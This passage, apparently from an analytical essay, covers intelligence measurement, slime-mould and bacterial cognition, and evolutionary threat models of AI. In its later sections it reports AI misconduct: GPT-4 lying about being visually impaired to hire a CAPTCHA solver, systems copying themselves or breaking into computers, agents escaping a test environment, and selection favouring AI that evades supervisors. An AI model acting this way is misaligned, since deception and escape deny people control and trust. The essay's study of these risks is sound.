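| Weakest ability | 20 to 22 | 0 to 0 |

On these scores, GPT-5 was strong at mathematics, reading and writing, but it scored zero for storing long-term memories. In the arithmetic mean, the strengths make up for that zero. Fourati objects that a system with such a gap is not general, whatever its average. The stricter formulas also have defects. If the weakest ability sets the score, the score would stay at zero even if the other nine abilities increased a thousandfold.

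Small technical choices also affect the score. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a very small number. If that number had been a thousand times smaller, GPT-5's score would have been about 8 instead of 16. His preferred measure, which averages the results over a range of formulas, rises from 7 to 24. Fourati says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

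An observer can avoid choosing weights by reporting each ability separately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a profile of ten faculties that shows, for each one, what percentage of a sample of people the system outperforms. This would reveal the imbalance in the invented system but might not reveal its growth. If a score of 100 is already higher than everyone's in the sample, a rise to 400 would not change the profile.

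Even a single ability can seem to grow explosively on one scale and steadily on another, because doubling at regular intervals makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, grows about tenfold a year. They say that AI abilities might grow in proportion to it, or only by a fixed step for each tenfold increase. But a score that follows the first pattern will follow the second if we record its logarithm instead. To choose between the two patterns, we need a unit with a meaning outside the test, such as hours of human work saved.

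The definition of a fast takeoff has a related weakness, since it measures from the point when AI reaches roughly human level. The hypothetical system may have passed that level years ago in one ability and still be far below it in the other, so its takeoff has no definite starting date. Everitt and colleagues report that Walsh asked why the human level should be a critical threshold for self-improvement. Good's argument suggests that the relevant threshold is the ability to design better AI, which a system could reach while remaining very bad at many things that people do easily.

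### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, published the essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his blog, The Technium, in 2017. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond a human, but some of its other abilities are much weaker than ours.

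Kelly expected AI to develop in the same way, with many new kinds of mind instead of one mind growing without limit, "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". He found no measure on which machine intelligence was growing exponentially, although the resources people put into it were. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that exponential effort produces AI progress one level at a time. Kelly admitted he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

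He also argued that no AI would surpass people at everything, because engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once. A machine that does everything would, on this view, be worse at each task than a machine built for it. That may be true, but a general system could be worse than the best specialised machine at every task and still be better than every human at every task.

Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) defends the ordinary use of the word "intelligence". It argues that the case for an intelligence explosion needs intelligence to exist only "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist", and it compares intelligence to physical strength. There may be no correct answer to whether a rock climber is stronger than a shot-putter, but both are stronger than a toddler.

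Kelly's position also makes the concept of intelligence less useful for recognising a dangerous system. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who believe intelligence is a single universal capacity, from pluralists, who see many capacities that no common measure can compare. It observes that when larger models do better on many tests, realists see progress towards general intelligence and pluralists see improvement at particular tasks. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and pluralists have to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is.

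The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), centred his reply to Kelly on the possibility that a machine could exceed humans in every relevant dimension of intelligence, in which case even Kelly would have to call it smarter. The weight given to each ability would then not matter, because a system that is ahead on every ability is ahead on any weighted average of them. The choice between an ordinary and a logarithmic scale would not matter either, since neither changes who is ahead.

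The weights matter less as a system approaches that point. Suppose a person scores 90 and 80 on the two abilities from the earlier example. When the system scores 100 and 20, its weighted average beats the person's only if the first ability has more than about 86 per cent of the weight. A year later, when the system scores 400 and 22, about 16 per cent is enough. These percentages depend on the units of the tests, but even an observer who rejects a single correct scale can see that the system now outscores the person on far more of the possible scales.

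Russell thought that the machine could get its way in a conflict with humans without beating them on every dimension. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's argument, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but Russell called this "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because humans allow it. Everitt and colleagues make a similar claim for universal intelligence, which they say "measures what matters for control". If two agents have conflicting goals and differ greatly in intelligence, the more intelligent one will typically succeed.

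A weakness could still limit a powerful system if its plans depended on the weak ability, but systems can sometimes get help. Schneider describes how GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites, and told the person it was visually impaired. *A Definition of AGI* calls the use of strengths to compensate for weaknesses "capability contortions" and warns that they can create a brittle illusion of generality. Such arrangements can indeed break down, since the hired person might have refused. But humans rely on similar arrangements, as when a general who cannot fly an aeroplane commands an air force.

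Russell's reply assumes that we can tell which dimensions are relevant. Some are easy to name, such as persuasion, planning, writing software and designing weapons, and an observer could track each of them without deciding how to combine them. Others may be harder to anticipate. Kelly expected people to invent ways of thinking that don't exist in biology, and testers might not think to look for an advantage of that kind.

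## Microbes and slime moulds as agents that people overlooked

Biologists have overlooked abilities in organisms because they did not think to test for them. Most assumed that an organism needed a brain to solve problems, but experiments since 2000 have given them reasons to doubt this. If people were slow to notice problem-solving in slime moulds and bacteria, they may also be slow to notice it in machines.

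Slijepcevic (2020), in *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning*, holds that every organism, from bacteria upwards, is a cognitive agent that gathers information about its surroundings, processes it and changes in response. Sugar dissolved in water, for example, is only potential information until a bacterium detects and acts on it. Slijepcevic draws the boundary of cognition at viruses, which he calls "half-alive". He thinks that AI experts, psychologists and people searching for extraterrestrial life would probably miss unfamiliar forms of intelligence because they take human intelligence as their standard.

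His conclusion depends largely on his definition. If sensing and responding are enough for cognition, all living things have it almost automatically, and no experiment could show otherwise. Some of his other claims go far beyond the evidence. He regards the world's bacteria as a single observer of the cosmos, partly because some of them evolved photosynthesis and so "discovered" electromagnetic waves. Another part of his argument depends on microbes or viruses reaching Earth from space, and he concedes that the critical evidence for this is lacking. Research on basal cognition usually makes the narrower claim that particular organisms without brains can do things that people thought required a brain.

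### A slime mould in a maze

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould that lives on rotting wood and spends most of its life as one enormous cell with millions of nuclei. According to Reid (*Thoughts from the forest floor*, 2023), it can cover 900 square centimetres and crawl up to 5 centimetres an hour. Dębińska (*Model organism as boundary object*, 2026) notes that people can see it pulsate only in time-lapse videos.

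By the early 1980s, biologists were keeping slime mould in laboratories to study how it moves and how it rejoins after being cut up. In Scientific American's *How Brainless Slime Molds Redefine Intelligence*, Reid recalls that in the earliest research "no one thought it could make choices". *粘菌が迷路を最短ルートで解く能力があることを世界で初めて発見* (2000), a press release from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, explains that people assumed the organism could not process information in a sophisticated way because it has no nervous system and consists only of protoplasm.

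In an experiment published in *Nature* as *Intelligence* (2000), Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues scattered pieces of a slime mould through a plastic maze and let them grow and merge until a single cell filled every corridor. Then they put food at the entrance and the exit. The cell withdrew from the dead ends but kept tubes along every route between the two food sources. It then abandoned the longer routes and kept one thick tube along the shortest. The researchers concluded that "cellular materials can show a primitive intelligence".

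NPR's *Slime Mould Smarts* (2000) reported that slime mould experts found the result "far from remarkable". They may have already known what the organism could do but never thought of calling it intelligence, or they may have thought the word did not fit.

The comparison with a rat in a maze calls for caution. The slime mould was already everywhere in the maze when the food arrived, so it did not have to search for the exit. Reid notes that nobody has made a slime mould solve the same maze twice to see whether it learns. In a different maze, the food's scent could spread only along the corridors, and he finds it unsurprising that the slime mould followed it along the shortest path.

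Reid also explains how a cell can find a short route without a map. Each part of the cell contracts rhythmically, and nearby food speeds up the rhythm, which draws fluid towards the food. Tubes thicken when they carry a lot of fluid and wither when they carry little. The shortest route can carry the most fluid, so its tubes survive.

In 2010, Tero, Takagi and colleagues set a slime mould a harder problem in *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design*. They laid out 36 pieces of food in the positions of cities around Tokyo and let it grow outwards from the capital. Over 21 runs, its networks were on average 1.75 times as long as the shortest network that could connect the cities, compared with 1.8 times for the real railway. In both, the average distance between two cities was about 15 per cent less than in the shortest network. The railway was more robust. Only 4 per cent of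 single breaks would have cut off part of it, compared with 14 per cent for the slime mould's networks when the researchers used bright light to stand in for mountains and water, and 20 per cent when they did not.

They then reproduced this behaviour with a short equation for each tube, dD/dt = f(|Q|) − D. D measures how easily fluid passes through the tube, Q is the flow, and f is a function that rises with the flow and then levels off. A tube with a high flow therefore widens, and an unused one disappears. With suitable settings, the simulation produced networks that balanced robustness against total length better than either the organism's or the railway's. A sceptic could compare this process to rainwater on a hillside, which also deepens the channels that carry the most water.

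Dębińska argues that comparisons between slime mould and human networks rest on analogy, metaphor and equivocation. To make the comparison, researchers have to turn a living body into a diagram of points and lines. Tero and colleagues showed that two such diagrams, one of a slime mould and one of a railway, scored similarly on three measures. The railway's engineers also had to deal with budgets and landowners, which neither diagram included.

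A later experiment by Reid's team provides better evidence of something like memory. A slime mould leaves a trail of slime as it moves and tends to avoid existing trails. The team put slime moulds behind a U-shaped barrier with food on the other side, and 23 out of 24 found their way round. When the researchers first coated the whole dish with slime, so that new trails no longer showed where a slime mould had been, only 8 out of 24 succeeded. The slime moulds had been using their trails as memory, which someone who looked for memory only inside the cell would have missed.

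### Bacteria that prepare for the next change

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* also lives in water and soil. When a mammal swallows it, the bacterium gets warmer and then runs short of oxygen. *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (Tagkopoulos and Liu, 2008), which Lyon describes in *The cognitive cell*, used this sequence to test whether bacteria can anticipate a change. When warmed, the bacteria switched on genes for coping with low oxygen as well as genes for coping with heat. A bacterium that only reacts to present conditions should switch on just the heat genes.

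This might have been an accident of how the genes are connected. To test this, the researchers repeatedly exposed bacteria to heat over many generations while keeping oxygen high, so that warmth no longer predicted a shortage. The two responses then no longer occurred together. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* takes this as a sign that the second response was useless or costly when the bacteria did not need it.

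Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found that *E. coli* shows similar anticipation when it encounters two sugars in sequence. In the gut, the bacteria encounter lactose first and maltose about three hours later, as *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* explains. Lactose switches on the genes for digesting maltose, so the bacteria are ready to digest maltose when it arrives. Bacteria that spent many generations in constant lactose lost this early response and the advantage it gave them.

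Yeast provides a check on this interpretation. Exposure to the stresses of early fermentation makes it resistant to later ones, but not the reverse. A general response to stress would protect yeast in both directions.

Mitchell and colleagues compare these responses to those of Pavlov's dogs, each of which learned during its own life to salivate at a signal that came before food. In the Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead*, Yitzhak Pilpel, who worked on the study, says that in microbes "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning". On this account, an individual bacterium inherits the anticipatory response and would keep producing it even if the order of the sugars changed. An observer who studied only individual bacteria could see the anticipation but would not find the evolutionary process that produced it.

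Slime moulds come closer to learning for themselves. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues made the air around slime moulds cold and dry every 30 minutes, and the slime moulds slowed down each time. After a few repetitions, the researchers stopped changing the air. About half of the slime moulds still slowed down when the next change was due, but they stopped doing so after a while.

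Evidence for anticipation in bacteria is still limited. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, which tested additional sugars and other carbon sources, identified only two earlier studies that had reported anticipation in *E. coli*.

### Levin's test for agency

The biologist Michael Levin argues that we should use experiments rather than definitions to judge how much of a mind an unfamiliar system has. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), he ranks systems by "persuadability", meaning the kind of tool that works best for changing what they do. We change a clock's behaviour by replacing its parts and a thermostat's by resetting its target. A dog responds to rewards, and a person may respond to reasons. Levin recommends that experimenters try several such tools on a new system and see which gives them the best prediction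 and control for the least effort. In his view, neither what a system is made of nor whether it evolved or was designed is enough to show how much of a mind it has.

Levin also denies that a sharp line separates real cognition from mere physics. Minds evolved gradually, so no creature with a mind had parents that entirely lacked one. Engineers can now combine living cells with robots in any proportion, and he asks how many cells a robot would need before the cells' cognition counted as the robot's.

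This approach lets people investigate a strange system before they agree on what intelligence is, but the result depends on which tools they try. For example, someone who never thought of offering food to a dog would find it no more persuadable than a clock.

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) argue that people easily detect intelligence in "medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds" through ordinary space, but not in things that work at other scales or on other kinds of problem. For example, when experimenters scramble the positions of a tadpole's facial features, the features still move to the right places as it becomes a frog. The paper treats this as problem-solving by a collective of cells, in a space of possible bodies.

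### Numbers that sort themselves

Cells are complicated, so a surprising ability might come from a mechanism that nobody has discovered yet. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose sorting algorithms, the short programs that computer science students learn for putting a list in order, because they are too simple to contain an undiscovered mechanism.

Normally, one program reads the list and sorts the numbers. The researchers instead gave each number its own copy of a rule and let all of them act at once. In their version of bubble sort, a number swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. They also made some numbers defective, so that those numbers did not move when the rule required it.

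Lists of 100 numbers still sorted themselves, and they handled defects better than the ordinary programs did. With three defective numbers that other numbers could still move, bubble sort left fewer than three mistakes on average.

The researchers also report "delayed gratification", the ability to move away from a goal to reach it later. They take the idea from the psychologist William James, who contrasted magnets with Romeo and Juliet. Two magnets drawn together stay pressed against whatever is between them, while the lovers find a way round the wall. Zhang and colleagues measured "sortedness", the percentage of numbers that are larger than the one to their left, with the first number always counting as correct. Sortedness sometimes fell before rising further. Their index of delayed gratification compares each rise with the fall before it, and for bubble sort it went from 0.24 with no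 defects to 0.37 with three. The algorithms had no rule for going round an obstacle or even for checking progress.

A short example shows what a sceptic could say about this. Here, bubble sort puts four numbers in order:

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls after the first swap, so the list appears to move away from its goal. But if we count all the pairs in the wrong order, including numbers that are not neighbours, the count falls with every swap. This is always true of bubble sort, with or without defects, because it swaps only neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap reduces the count by exactly one. It is also true of insertion sort, the other algorithm for which the index rose with the number of defects. Whether these lists show delayed gratification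 therefore depends on how we measure their distance from the goal.

The most surprising result was that when some numbers in a list followed one algorithm and the rest another, numbers with the same algorithm clustered for a while, although neither algorithm included a way to detect which one a neighbour was following. When the researchers mixed bubble sort with selection sort, the share of neighbours with the same algorithm rose from 50 per cent to 72 per cent and then returned to 50 per cent. In a control test, in which the two groups differed only in name, the peak was 65 per cent.

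Zhang and colleagues write that the numbers behave as though they had a strong affinity for each other, but they also offer a more ordinary explanation. Selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps as bubble sort, so the numbers using it reach their places sooner and arrive together, much as marathon runners end up among people of similar speed. A further test used repeated numbers, which allowed the groups to last to the end, and its results fitted this explanation.

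The researchers agree that "there is no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules. A sceptic would call the clustering a side effect and see no reason to describe it as intelligence, even of a basic kind. Still, even these simple and familiar programs had a tendency that was not written into their rules, so people who know every line of a program may not know everything it does.

### Morgan's canon and its opposite

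In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that observers should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. This rule, now known as Morgan's canon, has been standard among sceptics about animal minds ever since. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen him push his head through the railings in various places until the latch happened to lift, and then gradually get faster at it. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

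By this rule, none of the experiments above requires a higher faculty. Fluid moving through tubes explains how the slime mould solved the maze, and connections between genes explain how the bacteria behaved. Nakagaki's follow-up, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), suggests that a simple mechanism of interacting rhythms may account for his result.

The canon is harder to apply to unfamiliar systems, because ranking abilities as "higher" or "lower" requires the kind of single scale that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. It is not obvious, for example, whether a memory in a slime trail ranks above or below a memory in a brain. Zhang and colleagues want accurate estimates of agency, and they object that the canon guards only against overestimates. Overestimating a system's agency wastes effort, but if we underestimate it, we may miss what the system can do or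 treat it badly.

The remaining complaint is that "intelligence" now covers any kind of regulation. Zhang and colleagues define a goal as a state that a system has some ability to reach despite a range of challenges. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, and so does a kidney that keeps the blood's salt level steady. Levin would accept this, since he thinks agency comes in degrees. But then the discovery that slime moulds have some agency is less dramatic than it sounds, and it does not show that people could overlook a great deal of it.

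People also make the opposite mistake and see minds that are not there. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords and turned the user's statements into questions, somewhat like a psychotherapist. He reported that his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and a committee of experts found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans failed. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. He had been watching for tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number. The experts had credited him with arithmetic and missed his ability to read human bodies.

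These cases suggest that whether people overestimate or underestimate a system's intelligence depends on how it looks from outside. People gave too much credit to ELIZA, which used words, and to Hans, who seemed to answer questions, but too little to slime moulds, which are slow and silent. If AI follows the same pattern, a chatty program will seem cleverer than it is, and people will be more likely to underestimate one that quietly improves the design of other programs.

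### How long recognition took

Pfungst and Reid corrected opposite mistakes with similar experiments. Pfungst hid the questioner from the horse, and Reid hid the slime mould's trail under more slime. Performance collapsed in both cases, which showed that the horse had been relying on seeing the questioner and the slime mould on detecting its trail. Neither experiment required an agreed definition of intelligence.

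Researchers were slow to recognise what slime moulds could do. Laboratories had kept them for about two decades or more before Nakagaki's experiment, but the paper reporting it prompted many others. Researchers have since learned a great deal about the organism's abilities, but biologists have been slower to change their vocabulary. As late as 2023, Reid wrote that the belief that cognition requires a nervous system "remains pervasive", although he thought it faced a growing challenge.

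We cannot use this record to estimate how often people never notice an ability, because it includes only abilities that somebody eventually noticed. Those abilities were also modest, and hardly anyone suspected the organisms of having them. Many people are actively looking for signs of intelligence in AI, which should shorten the delay in recognising it. But biologists lost little by waiting, because *Physarum* was much the same organism in 2000 as when they first brought it into the laboratory. An AI system in a fast takeoff could change radically while researchers were still designing the right test.

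The slime mould's early observers were competent and watched it closely, but they were studying how it moved and missed its other abilities. Developers who test an AI system only on the tasks they built it for could likewise miss an ability that they would recognise at once in a suitable experiment.

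## What ants, microbes and pathogens suggest about greater powers

The biologists who misjudged slime moulds were far more capable than the organism they studied, but people could be less capable than an advanced AI. Some writers make this point by comparing people to ants or microbes, which humans affect all the time and which have no idea what a human is. In this analogy, the danger comes from an intelligence too great for people to understand. It is easy to confuse with another analogy, in which writers compare AI itself to a microbe, usually a dangerous one such as a virus. There, AI is dangerous even though it is not intelligent in the ordinary sense.

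### Ants that try to direct humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether people could usefully instruct an AI as far above them as they are above ants. He assumes that the AI would obey, but worries that it would have options no human has thought of, and that human concepts would fit those options badly. Nobody can give a direct example, because any option a human can describe is one that a human has thought of. He therefore imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts, and writes short memoirs by these humans.

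In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colony and kill anteaters with spears. They never develop science, and when a disease strikes the ants, nobody knows what to do. In the second, humans have more freedom, but their satisfaction comes from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before they are killed. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips because its goal is to make paperclips, a mistake people can foresee. The ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

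The next three memoirs add rules to prevent such surprises. Under one rule, humans may study disease in their spare time but must keep doing their old jobs, so they identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. Under another, they may only give the ants information, and they can tell them where food is but can't get across how infection works. Under the third, they may act on their theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise, so they can steer an infected ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug. The fungus destroys colonies that humans could have saved.

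The last two memoirs remove these limits. In one, humans may do anything except alter the ants' way of life, which is sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories that protect ant hills on Earth, while the ants do not know what a planet is. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because ants that could understand such possibilities would no longer be the ants whose wishes the Council wants to know.

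He concludes that many proposed methods of directing AI would serve people badly if AI were this far above them, though they may suit more modest systems. He suggests that the problem may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that solving it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts. He does not call it hopeless. Computer scientists have found methods that give good enough answers to many problems they do not expect to solve both exactly and quickly.

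### What people have that ants lack

Conitzer acknowledges that ants did not make humans, whereas people are making AI. He sets this difference aside because he wants to know what success would look like, not how anyone would achieve it. But the difference matters a great deal for recognising advanced AI, because developers can study AI in ways that ants cannot study humans. They can record how they trained a system, run it on problems of their choice and compare it with last year's version.

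People can also form concepts of things they cannot perceive. Nobody can see a radio wave or picture a space with ten dimensions, but engineers and mathematicians work with both. Unlike ants, people can wonder what caused a disturbance, propose an answer and build an instrument to check it.

For most of history, people had no concept of bacteria, and plague struck them much as the fungus strikes Conitzer's ants. But medieval ports learned to keep ships waiting for weeks during outbreaks, centuries before anyone had seen a bacterium. Scientists with brains no better than their ancestors' later discovered the cause, which ants could never do. Conitzer's argument therefore applies to AI only if there is something important that people could never understand, as ants could never understand infection.

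Conitzer considers the possibility that an AI might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still weigh in on its decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He sees no good reason to be confident that AI will be limited in this way, and notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after developing it. This example also seems to me to support the more hopeful view, since physicists have used quantum physics to design lasers and transistors without that intuition.

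His argument holds in a narrower form. People already have the general concept of a system more capable than themselves, but that doesn't give them concepts for the particular things such a system could do. Suppose someone had warned a general in 1800 that his next enemy would have weapons two centuries ahead of his own. He could have believed the warning and avoided battle, but he could not have hidden his army from satellites, because he would not have known there was anything overhead to hide from. A chess beginner is in a better position against a grandmaster, because the winning move, though the beginner cannot predict it, will be a legal move that the beginner knows how to make.

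An observer might therefore recognise early that an AI system is very capable and still misread much of what it does. Some precautions, such as limiting its access to money and laboratories, can be taken without knowing what options the system has, but guarding against a specific danger requires that knowledge. Slowed recordings like Hutter's would not provide it, since an ant could watch a chemist make an antifungal drug in slow motion for years and learn nothing.

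### Danger without understanding

Bacteria know no more about medicine than ants do, but they have evolved resistance to drugs people use to kill them. Suppose a patient carries a hundred million bacteria, one of which has a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug kills all the others. If the survivor and its descendants divide every half hour, there will be more than a hundred million bacteria again in thirteen and a half hours, and the drug will not work on them.

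Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug without any of them understanding what the drug is. The process requires variation, copying, selection and large numbers. A resistant bacterium that could not multiply would do no harm. If one bacterium in a hundred million is resistant, an infection of only a thousand bacteria has about one chance in a hundred thousand of including a resistant one, so the drug would almost certainly cure it.

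The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels applied this reasoning to "evolvable AI" in PNAS in April 2026. Their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals despite being far simpler than they are. The researchers argue that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence, because it would use resources that people need. They also warn that any imperfect attempt to control its reproduction would favour the variants best able to escape.

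*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows on a small scale how selection can change AI agents that have no information about it. The researchers gave arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers to twenty agents, all running on the same language model. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's. The agents had no memory and were not told the rules of payment or whether their answers were right.

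In one market, agents earned 100 units for each answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. At the start, the average agent wrote 309 tokens per problem, a rate that would bankrupt it in the fifth round. By the last of the 25 rounds, the average had fallen to 160 tokens, at which an agent would last until the seventeenth round, and accuracy had fallen from 37 per cent to 10 per cent. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end was descended from a single founder. In another market, which fined agents for wrong answers but did not charge for tokens, accuracy rose to 94 per cent.

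The rewording alone probably did not cause the fall, because accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent in a control test where the researchers replaced agents at random. With only ten runs, though, that rise could have been chance. The experiment does not show that AI agents would evolve this way by themselves, since the researchers arranged the copying and the bankruptcies. Customers who checked the answers would also stop paying for wrong ones. But someone who tracked only the agents' accuracy would have seen it fall and missed that the agents were getting better at surviving.

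*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model that also leaves out the agents' understanding. It represents AI behaviour as inherited probabilities and does not require the systems to reason about their own survival. Many of the model's parameters are hard to estimate, so it is more useful for showing that such a process is coherent than for predicting whether one will occur.

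### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would subject AI to natural selection on a large scale. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that he started from three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, they must pass on their traits, and some traits must lead to more survival or reproduction than others. None of these conditions mentions genes or intelligence. AI seems to meet all three, since companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and abandon those that do badly.

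Hendrycks expected selection to favour selfish AI, even if nobody wanted such AI. By selfish, he meant that it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose a company has to retire one of two equally useful AI agents. If switching one off would be expensive because daily operations depend on it, the company will retire the other. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law also has more options than one told never to break it, so it may make more money, and rival companies may then copy it.

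Natural selection sometimes favours animals that help others, particularly relatives or neighbours who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubted that this would protect people, because they are not related to AI systems and would have little to offer systems that surpassed them in everything. He also expected AI to evolve much faster than animals, because a new generation might take minutes instead of years.

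Hendrycks's worst outcome still depends on intelligence, since he expected people to lose control to systems that were both selfish and more intelligent than humans. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry place less weight on intelligence. In a passage Boudry quotes, they call human-level AI "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity" and suggest that the ability to evolve may be a more critical milestone.

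### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. They object that Hendrycks started with a broad meaning of "natural selection", which includes breeding, but drew a conclusion that follows only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Breeders often killed dogs that attacked people, so many breeds became gentle. AI companies likewise decide which systems to develop, change and release, and they have reasons to weed out deceitful ones. Boudry and Friederich call such AI domesticated, but they do not equate that with safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI to kill.

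Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), extends this reply to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They described the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents produce modified versions of themselves, as a step towards evolution outside human control. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of reproducing in this system depends largely on its scores in coding tests that people chose.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think comparing AI with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which do not affect whether people can control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could make it harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. I am not convinced, because a chess program can act only on a chessboard. An agent that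 can write software and use the internet might use similar gains in ability to evade its supervisors.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that testers can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and so could miss a rare but catastrophic fault. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes some risk but notes that dog breeders knew nothing about genetics either. The reply also cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. A reader of Boudry's essay added that in July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These cases weaken Boudry's claim that AI has been under "total domestication" for its whole history. They are not yet evolution, as Müller and colleagues accept for the tests they cite. Evolution would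 require the copies to differ, pass on their differences and multiply at different rates.

Bacteria can acquire resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages, without waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that an AI might similarly find and incorporate code that helped it survive. Boudry and Friederich argue that such borrowing mixes lines of descent, so natural selection explains less. They may be right, but borrowing would also make AI adapt faster, which matters more to anyone trying to stop it.

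Boudry thinks that some AI will probably go feral one day and start reproducing without human control. He agrees that attempts to destroy it would favour the versions hardest to destroy. But he expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AI would help the defenders. He also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is limited comfort, since the Black Death killed a large share of Europe's population without threatening the human species.

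Boudry makes one exception, for a rogue AI that improves itself so quickly that it wins permanently before anyone can respond. He considers this very implausible, but it means his reassurance depends on defenders noticing the threat in time.

### Manheim's objections

David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) that the differences between AI and disease matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences over a very long time and have been studied extensively. AI could attack computers, infrastructure, economies and governments as well as bodies, and few of these are known to be robust.

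Societies also have more experience controlling disease than controlling AI. Laboratories have safety standards, health authorities collect reports of infections, and an international treaty bans biological weapons. Manheim found nothing comparable for AI in 2024, but that finding is now dated. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) describe governance frameworks that cover a model's capabilities, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release, although they consider these insufficient for AI that can evolve.

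One reader objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Another, posting as Steve, argued that no analogy is good or bad in general. He wrote that he and Manheim had very similar anatomy but probably quite different taste in films, so it made no sense to ask whether they were similar overall. Manheim accepted some limited comparisons, for example that COVID-19 shows the need to act early against anything that grows exponentially. He still rejected the general claim that AI, like pathogens, poses uncontrollable risks.

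By Steve's standard, the pathogen analogy works for the claim that something can spread and do great harm without understanding anything. Manheim's differences don't affect that claim, but they do make it less likely that people would cope with feral AI as well as they have coped with disease. Human bodies and their parasites have long been adapting to each other, which helps explain why parasites so rarely wipe out their hosts, but power grids and banks have not adapted to AI in this way.

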